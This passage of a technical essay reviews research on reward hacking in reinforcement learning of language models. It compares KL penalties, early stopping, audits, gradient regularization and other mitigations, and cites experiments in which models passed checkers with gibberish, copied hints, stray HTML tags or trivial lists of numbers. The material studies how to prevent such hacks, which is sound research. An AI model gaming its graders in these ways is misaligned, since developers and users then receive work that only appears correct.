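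A β of 0.0001 might do this over a very long run, even though its pull on each token is tiny. With GRPO's estimate, the average pull on a token's score before normalization is β times the difference between its probability under the reference model and under the policy. If the reference gives a token 0.3 and the policy gives it 0.1, the pull is 0.00002. An accepted response with an advantage of 0.77 would push the same token up by about 0.69 if it contained it. But many tokens have no bearing on whether a response passes, and for them the pushes from accepted and rejected responses roughly cancel over time. The penalty always pulls in the same direction, so its effect can build up. This would fit the finding that a penalty made little difference in one pass through the data yet seemed useful in prolonged training.

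As training moves the policy away from the reference model, the KL term grows relative to the rest of the objective and eventually slows learning. NVIDIA's developers responded with what they call a hard reset, replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clearing the optimizer's state. Their first run ended in instability and falling validation scores despite the penalty. The second run kept the same settings after a hard reset, and the scores rose again. Later runs combined resets with other changes, such as more responses per prompt and a longer context window.

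With the full recipe, the model improved by 14.7 percent on mathematics and 13.9 percent on coding. These gains also reflect the long training and varied data, and the recovery after a reset could be due as much to clearing the optimizer as to the new reference. The resets are used here to keep the model learning rather than to remedy hacking.

Xu and colleagues recommend β = 0 as the best practical setting, even though they noticed a decline in performance at that setting when training continued over hundreds of gradient steps. Their recommendation makes sense if the developer intends to stop before the decline.

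*Scaling Up RL* offers a different explanation for the disagreement. It suggests that the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models, which have had no fine-tuning on worked examples, whereas NVIDIA started from a model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning. Such a model has more worth preserving. DAPO and Dr. GRPO did start from base models, but some other recipes don't fit this explanation. R1-Zero started from a base model and used a penalty, while Zhao and colleagues trained NVIDIA's starting model without a penalty and shortened its reasoning by about 80 percent with no loss of accuracy. Training length seems a better explanation, since Hatamizadeh and colleagues, in another project led from NVIDIA, found they could do without the penalty in a single pass.

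### A fixed checker can still have loopholes

A programmatic checker gives the same response the same verdict throughout training, as does a learned reward model if the developer leaves it unchanged. The argument from distributional shift depends on this consistency, so it doesn't distinguish checkers from reward models. In both cases the policy's responses change, and training can move them towards whatever errors the scorer makes.

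In the coding task from the first section, for example, the tests gave the correct verdict on six of the first eight programs (75 percent). They accepted three correct programs and rejected three flawed ones, but also accepted two flawed ones. In the later group, they accepted two correct programs and five flawed ones and rejected one flawed one, so only three of eight verdicts were correct (37.5 percent). The tests had not changed. Their accuracy fell because the policy produced more of the programs that they misjudged.

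The case for β = 0 therefore also depends on the checker making few errors that training can find. This is plausible for mathematics problems with a single known answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several verifiers in reinforcement learning on mathematics. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently graded responses to 1,000 sampled training questions. When the verifier was a small language model trained for the study, the training reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged sharply after about 450 iterations. The policy had learned to pass with single symbols or gibberish, and training eventually collapsed. With a rule-based verifier, the two scores stayed close.

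These results support the preference for rules over learned judges. So does DeepSeek's decision not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. The results also show that relying on a verifier's measured accuracy is risky, since the verifier that failed had performed strongly on a fixed set of responses before training began. GPT-4o can make mistakes too, and any error it shared with the rule-based verifier would not show up as a gap between the scores.

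Even in mathematics, the reliability of a rule-based checker depends on how developers prepare the questions. *DAPO* converted answers into integers because its rules could misread more complicated expressions. If the answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, a language model rewrote the question to ask for *a* + *b* + *c*. The integer is easy to read, but some wrong answers produce the same one. If the correct expression is (1 + √5)/2, the expected integer is 8, and a response that wrongly reaches (2 + √3)/3 also gives 8. Such coincidences are probably too scattered for the policy to learn a general trick from them. This is a better defence of the checker than the claim that it does not suffer from distributional shift.

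In *Scaling Up RL*, a mathematics response passes if either of two verifiers accepts it. This rejects fewer correct answers, but it also accepts every wrong answer that either verifier would accept. For code, the reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a program that handles only the easy cases still receives partial reward. *Scaling Up RL* says that verifiable rewards avoid the vulnerabilities of learned reward models, but also credits the KL penalty with "mitigating overfitting to spurious reward signals".

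A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the question is multiple-choice. Adly and colleagues trained on multiple-choice medical questions with β at zero, and they acknowledge that a model may choose the right option through incorrect reasoning. With four options, about two in a group of eight random guesses would pass, and GRPO would reinforce whatever reasoning preceded them. If the intended task is sound clinical reasoning, those responses are hacks. They also list reward hacking among the problems they met in training, and they added separate rewards for format and reasoning quality.

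The further premise is weakest for programming. About 82 percent of the programs that passed the weaker competition test suite from the first section were wrong. A policy trained on such tests can find an error in them without producing unusual responses, because ordinary wrong programs already pass.

This does not mean that developers should restore the penalty at its usual strength. By the optimum formula in the previous section, a β of 0.001 would do almost nothing to stop a model from exploiting a loophole that training had already begun to reward. Experiments that leave a loophole open and vary β could test whether a stronger penalty would help.

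## The view that every such limit is a form of stopping early

Sceptics accept that a strong enough KL penalty would reduce hacking, but they think it would work only in the same way as ending the run sooner. On a graph of true reward against the policy's distance from the reference model, the curve rises early in training because the proxy is mostly right, then falls because the remaining gains in proxy reward come from the proxy's errors. On this view, a penalty determines where on the curve the policy ends up but doesn't change the curve, so a developer could do equally well by training without a penalty and stopping at the same point.

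The claim could fail in two ways. The true reward might never start to fall, in which case stopping early only loses capability. Or a penalty might lead to a policy with a higher true reward than early stopping gives at the same distance from the starting policy.

### The overoptimization curve

The view goes back to RLHF experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They optimized a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-*n* sampling, and tracked its gold score. Best-of-*n*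 sampling draws *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the following formula fits the reinforcement learning runs well:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The initial policy scores zero. The coefficient *a* governs the early gains, and *b* governs how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh them. The curve peaks where its slope, *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, is zero, which happens at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the peak is at *d* = e^1.5, or about 4.5, a divergence of about 20 nats.

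| KL divergence (nats) | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

In this example, the policy has made 85 percent of the possible gain by the time the divergence reaches a quarter of its value at the peak. Beyond 148 nats, the policy scores worse than it did before training.

The position of the peak is very sensitive to *b*. Lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. In the experiments, larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, while *a* hardly changed. The best stopping point therefore depends on the quality of the proxy, which a developer without a gold model cannot determine from the training run.

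Gao and colleagues tried several formulas before choosing this one, so the close fit alone is fairly weak evidence. Best-of-*n* sampling provided a better test. For that method, they chose the formula *d*(*a* − *bd*) using data up to *n* = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Simple random noise in the proxy would make the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but not fall.

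### What the KL penalty changed

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, β, in a further set of runs with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Changing β did not change the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, an effect they call "akin to early stopping".

The number of training steps can serve the same purpose. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Stopping after half as many steps therefore gives about half the value of *d*.

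At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. A developer who could see only the proxy would therefore have overrated the penalized runs.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result on penalties may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. The result also does not extend to every kind of limit. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to make the same progress, yet it reached a higher peak gold score. The choice of method can therefore raise the highest true reward attainable, even if the KL penalty did not. They also found that PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

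Their formula suggests that fresh information about the true reward would help more than a penalty. The developer could divide the same total distance into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model on new labels for each stage. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up, the final score rises by *bd* log *k*. In the example above, using four stages instead of one would raise the score at *d* = 4.5 from 1.79 to about 4.3. Gao and colleagues left this prediction for others to test.

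### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the curve to methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the true reward. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length changed the relation between divergence and win rate, which counts against the idea that no regularizer can move the curve. But the win rate still eventually declined, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

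Other results suggest that a decline is only one possible outcome. Moya and colleagues simulated RLVR with small policies that choose among a fixed set of responses, of which the verifier initially accepted two thirds. When hacks made up half of the accepted responses at the start, correctness fell throughout the run. At 30 percent, it rose and then fell, and at 10 percent it was still rising at the end. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could also remove the decline. In the mathematics runs described in the previous section, the reward from a rule-based verifier stayed close to GPT-4o's grades, so there was no decline for early stopping to prevent.

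None of these experiments fits the curve to a reasoning model trained against a test suite. The formula would have to change for that setting, because it allows the true reward to fall without limit, while the proportion of correct responses cannot go below zero.

### Why a proxy helps and then hurts

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall with geometry. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions given less weight. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function of a point's position, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. The proxy's error is the angle between its direction and that of the true reward.

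Inside the solid, training moves straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it must follow that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest, and that direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the proxy and the true reward are vectors of length 1, 40 degrees apart. Inside the solid, each unit of movement in the proxy's direction raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.77, the cosine of 40 degrees. The path then meets a face whose perpendicular is 30 degrees from the proxy's direction, and sliding along the face raises the proxy by only 0.5 per unit. If the true reward points almost straight into the face, its angle to the path may be 100 degrees, and the true reward falls by 0.17 per unit. If it points mostly along the face, the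 angle may be only 20 degrees, and the true reward rises by 0.94 per unit.

As training continues and the path meets more faces, the proxy reward rises less and less per unit of movement. This makes further movement more likely to lower the true reward, so the harm tends to come late in training.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated problems, such as finding a way across a grid. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. One of their two ways of increasing optimization was to reduce the weight of an entropy bonus. They therefore treated weaker regularization as more optimization, so their experiments cannot test whether regularization is equivalent to stopping early.

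### A cautious stopping rule and its cost

The geometry also provides a rule for when to stop. The developer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the rule divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy has moved. For a proxy vector of length 1, training stops when this rate drops below sin θ, which is the lowest rate at which no possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy would fall.

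With a limit of 40 degrees, the threshold is 0.64, so the rule would stop training at the face in the example, where the rate is 0.5. If the face's perpendicular were 60 degrees from the proxy's direction, the rate would be 0.87 and training would continue.

The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it also gave up a lot of true reward. In the example, it stops at the face whether the true reward is about to fall by 0.17 or rise by 0.94. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10 percent in randomly generated problems to about 44 percent in one where the agent walks beside a cliff. The median loss in the random problems was only about 0.1 percent, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss there.

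The stopping rule also requires an estimate of the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, which cannot be obtained from the proxy alone. If the angle is larger than the developer assumed, the result may be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule finds the policy with the best worst case along a single training path. They also derive a regularizer that finds the best worst case among all policies, by penalizing the component of the policy's position perpendicular to the proxy's direction. This counts against the sceptics, because with a reliable bound on the proxy's error, a suitable penalty can lead to a better policy than any on the original path.

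### The label-swapping proof

Moya and colleagues make the sceptics' strongest formal argument. They ask whether any method can guarantee *selective control*, which means lowering the probability of hacks without lowering the probability of correct responses. The method may use everything that RLVR produces, including the prompts, responses, verdicts, gradients and policy parameters, but it has no other information about which accepted responses are correct. The verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct response.

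For the proof, suppose the verifier accepts two programs, A and B. Consider one possible world in which A is correct and B is a hack, and another in which the reverse is true.

1. Training starts from the same policy in both worlds, and the verifier accepts both programs in both worlds.
2. The rewards are therefore the same, and so is the whole training record. Any method that relies on this record makes the same update in both worlds.
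3. If A is correct, the update must make B less probable without making A less probable.
4. If B is correct, the update must make A less probable without making B less probable.
5. No update can do both, so the method fails in at least one of the worlds.

A KL penalty cannot avoid this problem, because it depends only on the policy and the reference model, which are the same in both worlds. Clipping, entropy control and a stopping rule that uses only the training record cannot avoid it either. Random choices do not help, since they carry no information about which world is real.

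A similar comparison shows that the training record cannot reveal hacks. Suppose every accepted response is correct in one world and some are hacks in another, but the record is the same in both. A monitor that reads only the record raises an alarm equally often in each, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Hacks are still hard to locate even when they are known to exist. If two worlds share a record but a given accepted response is a hack in one and correct in the other, the monitor's label for that response has at least a 50 percent chance of being wrong in one of them.

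The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible pattern of verifier errors, but a method can still succeed on a particular task. In the coding task from the first section, the prompt asked for the second-largest distinct value, and anyone who understands the word "distinct" can tell that the program is wrong because it doesn't account for repeated numbers. The training record includes the prompt, but the proof assumes nothing about how its wording relates to correctness. Once a developer can use that knowledge, they can rule out one of the two worlds, and the argument no longer applies. A developer with good evidence that the reference model seldom hacks is in a similar position and can rely on the earlier bound on hack probability.

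### How a penalty can differ from stopping

The theorem does not show that a penalty is equivalent to early stopping. The two can be compared in a simple model from the same paper, which has one prompt and three responses: a correct one, a hack that is also accepted, and one that fails. If training could move the policy directly, as in the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, the steepest path to a higher pass rate would take probability from the failure and split it equally between the two accepted responses. Gradient training instead adjusts the policy's parameters, and in this example it favours whichever accepted response is already more common.

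Suppose the failing response starts with a probability of 50 percent and the two accepted responses with 30 and 20 percent. The table compares two policies that pass 90 percent of the time. One was trained without a penalty until it reached that pass rate. The other is the exact optimum under a KL penalty with β of about 0.46, and it keeps the accepted responses in their original ratio of three to two.

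| Response | Start | No penalty, stopped early | Optimum with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common accepted response | 30% | 62% | 54% |
| Rarer accepted response | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Failure | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The penalty gives 36 percent correctness and early stopping gives 28 percent if the rarer response is the correct one, compared with 54 and 62 percent if the more common response is correct. So the two limits are not equivalent in this model, and the penalty does better when the reference model hacks more often than it succeeds. We can't tell from the verifier's labels whether it does.

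Moya and colleagues found a comparable reversal in a simulation with a different regularizer, which penalizes the size of the reward gradient. They evaluated the same runs under two opposite labellings of the accepted responses. Without the regularizer, every recorded update was selective under the first labelling and none was selective under the second. At the highest weight they tried, updates were no longer selective under the first labelling and were selective under the second less than 25 percent of the time.

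### What audits add

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on an artificial task: replacing six digits with pairs of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty.

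On average over five runs, acceptance rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The hack share rose from 56 to 98 percent. Each run needed only 320 sampled responses. The model had learned the hack beforehand and already used it in 39 percent of its responses, so the experiment shows how fast training can amplify a familiar hack. None of the runs used a KL penalty, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether one would have done better than stopping early.

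The researchers then added audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. Their method, *projected audit correction*, uses the audited responses to estimate which change in the parameters would increase hacks fastest. It removes the part of that change that would also affect the pass rate, then moves the parameters in the direction opposite to what remains. To a first approximation, the correction does not change how fast the pass rate grows. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so if the pass rate does not fall and hacks become rarer, correct responses must become more common.

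Correctness reached 97.2 percent with audits of every accepted response and 95.2 percent with audits of a random quarter of them, about 72 per run. The labels seem to matter more than the projection, because a simpler correction without the projection ended slightly higher, at 98.4 and 96.1 percent respectively. However, the simpler correction improved more slowly. After five rounds of full auditing, it had reached 65.6 percent correctness on a separate set of prompts, compared with 85.0 percent for the projected version.

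These audits were free and always right. In practice, a developer would need human reviewers or a much more thorough set of tests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million responses, so auditing even 1 percent would take about 53,000 checks. Each check would have to catch errors the original verifier missed.

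## The view that better regularizers can avoid the trade-off

The sceptics focus on how far a policy moves from the reference model. Some researchers reply that the direction of the move matters more, because two policies at the same distance can differ greatly in how often they hack the reward.

In the coding task from the first section, three of the first eight programs were correct, two were hacks and three failed. Suppose training moves 25 percentage points of probability away from the failing programs. If the correct programs receive it all, correctness rises from 37.5 to 62.5 percent, at a KL divergence of 0.18 nats. If the hacks receive it all, correctness stays at 37.5 percent and the divergence is 0.21 nats. The pass rate is 87.5 percent either way. The KL penalty is almost the same for both updates, whereas a regularizer that favoured the first would reduce hacking without reducing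 learning.

Verdicts alone cannot guarantee this, as the label-swapping proof showed. Each method therefore needs some further assumption about where the verifier's errors lie.

### Gradient regularization

One such assumption is that errors form sharp peaks in the proxy reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge model that rates a wrong answer highly because of its formatting. A small change to the formatting would remove the high score, while a good answer would keep its score after a slight rewording.

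The method penalizes steepness in the expected proxy reward. Training maximizes the expected proxy reward minus γ times the squared norm of its gradient, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient lists how fast the expected proxy reward changes with each of the model's parameters, and its norm measures the overall slope.

Suppose one peak rises by 1 over a distance of 0.1 and another rises by 1 over a distance of 2. Their slopes are 10 and 0.5, and the squares of those slopes are 100 and 0.25. With γ at 0.01, the penalty is 1 on the steep slope, equal to the peak's full height, and 0.0025 on the gentle slope. The slope is zero at the top of either peak, and so is the penalty, so the method works by discouraging the climb.

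The argument that this reduces errors has three steps:

1. Penalizing the gradient steers training towards flat regions, where small changes in the parameters hardly change the expected proxy reward.
2. Small changes in the parameters change the responses slightly. In a flat region, similar responses must therefore usually receive similar proxy scores.
3. If similar responses also have similar true rewards, a large gap between their proxy scores must be an error. A policy in a flat region produces fewer of these pairs.

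For the third step, Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the proxy's excess loss, which measures how much worse its scores predict preferences than the true reward would. Suppose the proxy scores of two similar responses differ by more than *K*, while their true rewards differ by at most a smaller amount *M*. The excess loss is then at least

$$2\,[\sigma(K)-\sigma(M)]^2\,P$$

where σ is the logistic function and *P* is the probability that the policy produces such a pair. With *K* at 2 and *M* at 0.5, the bound is 0.13*P*. Lowering *P* removes this source of error but doesn't make the proxy accurate elsewhere.

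An exact calculation of the penalty's effect would need second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from the difference between two gradients. They compute the gradient *g* of the loss, shift the parameters by a small multiple ε of *g*, and compute a second gradient *g*′ on the same responses. (This ε is not the clipping range.) They then restore the original parameters and update them with

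$$g+\gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}$$

If the slope changes quickly, the two gradients differ a lot and the correction is large. Reusing the responses keeps the added time small, because generating text takes most of the time. In the mathematics runs, generation took 7.4 seconds per step on average, and the correction lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, so each step took about 1 percent longer.

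### Results with judges and rules

Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward for correctness came either from a rule that checked the final answer or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model that had access to the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models solved after training.

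| Regularization | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When trained against the judge, the unregularized 1.5B policy ended far below its starting accuracy. The 0.5B policy learned to exploit the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and its gradient norm rose as the hacking began. The KL penalty prevented the 1.5B policy's collapse, and gradient regularization did better still. With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's accuracy by eight points, while gradient regularization raised it by four. We would expect these results from a method that avoids the trade-off.

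The comparison is somewhat unfair to the KL penalty. Its β of 0.05 came from earlier RLHF experiments without further tuning. The gradient penalty's γ was also untuned, but gradient regularization used a higher learning rate, chosen after trying two. Only the 0.5B results are averages over three seeds. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, but the 0.5B policy's accuracy peaked early in the unregularized judge run, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have lost less accuracy than the table shows.

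A second experiment addresses that objection. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies against learned reward models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They stopped every run early according to its win rate, the share of comparisons the policy won against a reference response. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the final comparisons. A 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2 percent without regularization, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 59.2 percent with gradient regularization. When they repeated the whole procedure three times with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

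These results are evidence against the claim that a regularizer does nothing beyond early stopping, because the unregularized runs also used early stopping. But the stopping rule relied on win rates, which are closer to the true reward than a verifier's verdicts are.

The gains with rule-based rewards are harder to interpret. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 1.5B policy reached 57.6 percent with gradient regularization and 54.8 percent without it. On the hardest fifth of the questions, the unregularized policy fell from 15.2 percent at step 250 to 14.3 percent at step 1,000, while the regularized policy rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent. Ackermann and colleagues call the decline a form of reward hacking because training concentrated on easy questions. But the decline does not involve wrong answers being accepted as correct, so these results are better evidence that the method helps learning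 than that it prevents hacks.

### Why resetting the reference differs from lowering β

Ackermann and colleagues also argue that reference resets regularize the gradient indirectly. Developers of long reasoning runs had used resets to keep the model learning, but here the purpose is to find policies for which the proxy is more accurate.

In theory, resets should only weaken the penalty. If the optimum from one round becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies each probability by e^(*r*/β) again. After *i* rounds, the result is

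$$\pi_i(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is also the optimum of a single round with a coefficient of β/*i*. For a verifier that gives 1 or 0, this can remove the protection that the original penalty offered. At β = 0.1, a hack that starts at one in a million reaches 2 percent at the first optimum and 99.8 percent at the second.

Training on Reddit summaries gave different results. A larger reward model supplied the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and both methods used a tuned β. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each policy's summary beat a reference summary.

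| Policy | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For Pythia 1B, no value of β with a fixed reference worked as well as resetting the reference. In one comparison, a policy with β at 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps reached roughly the same proxy reward by step 1,200 as a policy with β at 0.06 and no resets, but had significantly higher true reward. Lowering β to β/*i* on the same schedule while keeping the original reference also helped, but less than resetting.

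The way the policy reaches the optimum explains this. After each reset, the gradient norm rose sharply and the proxy reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, further training lowered the gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's error together. The next round therefore started from a policy whose responses the reward model could score more reliably. Longer rounds generally gave better results, the opposite of what one would expect from an early-stopping account.

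This doesn't establish that flatness caused the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also suggest that a declining β did worse because only a reset explicitly keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous round. A direct test would need to change flatness without changing the reference. Their explicit gradient penalty comes closer to that because it doesn't use a reference model.

### Discounting updates whose sign is fragile

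*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to individual responses. An error in the reward matters most when it reverses the sign of a response's advantage, because training then makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, estimates how much the reward model would have to change to reverse that sign.

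A typical reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called features, and takes a weighted sum of them as the score. Let *A* be the response's advantage and *D* the distance between its features and the group's average features. The smallest change in the weights that can reverse the sign is

$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{D}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the assumed size of the reward model's error. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average. Their Δ values are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε at 0.2, the first response keeps 60 percent of its advantage, while the second gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less probable. The method can therefore discourage high-scoring outliers without any label showing that they are wrong.

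The method sets ε so that a chosen fraction of each batch falls below it. Ono and colleagues tried fractions from 10 to 50 percent. They obtained these win rates on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B and β set to 0.01.

| Method | End of training | Best point during training |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 55.8 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 62.1 |

SignCert-PO leads by 39 points at the end of training, but the lead would be about 6 points if a developer could stop each run at its best point. Most of the benefit is therefore protection against training for too long, which early stopping could also provide if the developer knew when to stop. Only the remaining 6 points support the view that direction matters.

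The advantage also varied between models. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same task, SignCert-PO reached 66.0 percent and Dr. GRPO 66.9, while a method that keeps the policy within the range of its earlier behaviour reached 78.3. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, SignCert-PO led 89.0 to 87.3 percent in a single run.

Ono and colleagues say that the KL penalty controls how far the policy moves and SignCert-PO controls which directions it moves in. Their sweep of β suggests that training needs both. At β = 0.001, the true reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr. GRPO with the same penalty. SignCert-PO widened the range of workable β values but still needed the KL penalty.

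### A penalty that charges more for rare responses

Another proposal keeps a penalty on distance but changes how to measure it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, penalize the chi-squared divergence between the policy's occupancy measure (the action frequencies that served as coordinates in the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues) and the reference model's. Comparing occupancy matters for agents that act over many steps, because small differences in their choices can lead them into very different situations. For a model that gives one response to each prompt, it amounts to the distribution of responses, and the divergence is

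$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1$$

The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas this measure grows with the ratio itself. The two differ most on responses that the reference model almost never gives. The table compares two changes that have the same KL divergence, with all other responses grouped as one.

| Change in one response's probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
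|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| From one in a million to 0.01 | 0.08 | 100 |

The chi-squared divergence also limits how much any score's average can change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most the score's standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of the divergence. This limit is 0.4 standard deviations in the first row and 10 in the second. A score that depends only on whether the policy gives the response in question reaches the limit.

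A small KL divergence does not limit how many standard deviations the average outcome can move. The rarer a response is in the reference model, the further the average can move, in standard deviations, at the same KL divergence. If the rare response does enormous damage, a policy can stay close to the reference in KL terms and still have a disastrous average outcome.

Laidlaw and colleagues combine this limit with an assumption that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, *c*, across the reference model's responses. If we measure each gain over the reference model in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, then

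$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Raising the right-hand side raises a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. In the coding task, suppose the first eight programs are typical of the reference model, so that *c* is 0.6. A policy that always passes, with three correct programs for every two hacks, has a chi-squared divergence of 0.6. The bound guarantees that at least 50 percent of its programs are correct, and 60 percent actually are. The later group, with two correct programs, five hacks and one failure, has a divergence of 0.77. For that group, the bound allows correctness to fall by up to 15 percentage points, and it fell by 12.5.

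The guarantee requires knowing *c*, which someone has to estimate by checking a sample of the reference model's accepted responses. When verdicts are 1 or 0, the KL divergence also provides useful limits if hacks are rare, because the damage a single response can do to the average is bounded. The chi-squared penalty makes those limits much tighter, but it penalizes a rare correct solution as heavily as a rare hack. It would suit tasks the reference model can already solve, but would hinder learning where correct solutions are initially very rare.

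### Using the reference model's likelihood selectively

The clearest test with programmatic checks comes from instruction following, where prompts combine a request with a constraint that a program can check, such as a required number of numerals. The program does not check whether the response answers the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, report that DeepSeek V4 Pro met a requirement for exactly five numbers with little more than "No. 0 1 2 3 4", although it gave a substantive explanation when the prompt contained only the request.

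The CALIF method uses the reference model's likelihood to correct the reward selectively. It computes the average log-probability per token that the reference model assigns to a response given only the request. A response that satisfies the constraint but ignores the request should score poorly on this measure.

Before training, the reference model writes one response to the full prompt and one to the request alone. The scores of these two responses usually set a lower and an upper bound for that prompt. CALIF then adjusts the verifier's reward as follows:

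- below the lower bound, the response keeps its ordinary reward
- between the bounds, a response with a positive reward receives a bonus of 0.1
- above the upper bound, the reward is zero.

The upper bound prevents a new kind of hack. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded higher likelihood, the policy wrote long, repetitive text that was easy to predict, and average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The table gives results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with GPT-5.6 Sol rating response quality from 1 to 10.

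| Training | Constraints satisfied (percent) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| Verifier reward, β = 0.001 | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| Verifier reward, β = 0.05 | 23.00 | 3.98 |
| Verifier reward plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 |
| CALIF, β = 0.001 | 28.78 | 4.01 |

An ordinary KL penalty with a β of 0.05 restores quality here but loses almost all the improvement in meeting constraints, much as the sceptics claim. CALIF keeps about a third of the improvement without lowering quality. It is unclear how much useful capability CALIF loses, because many of the extra passes under the plain verifier reward came from poor answers.

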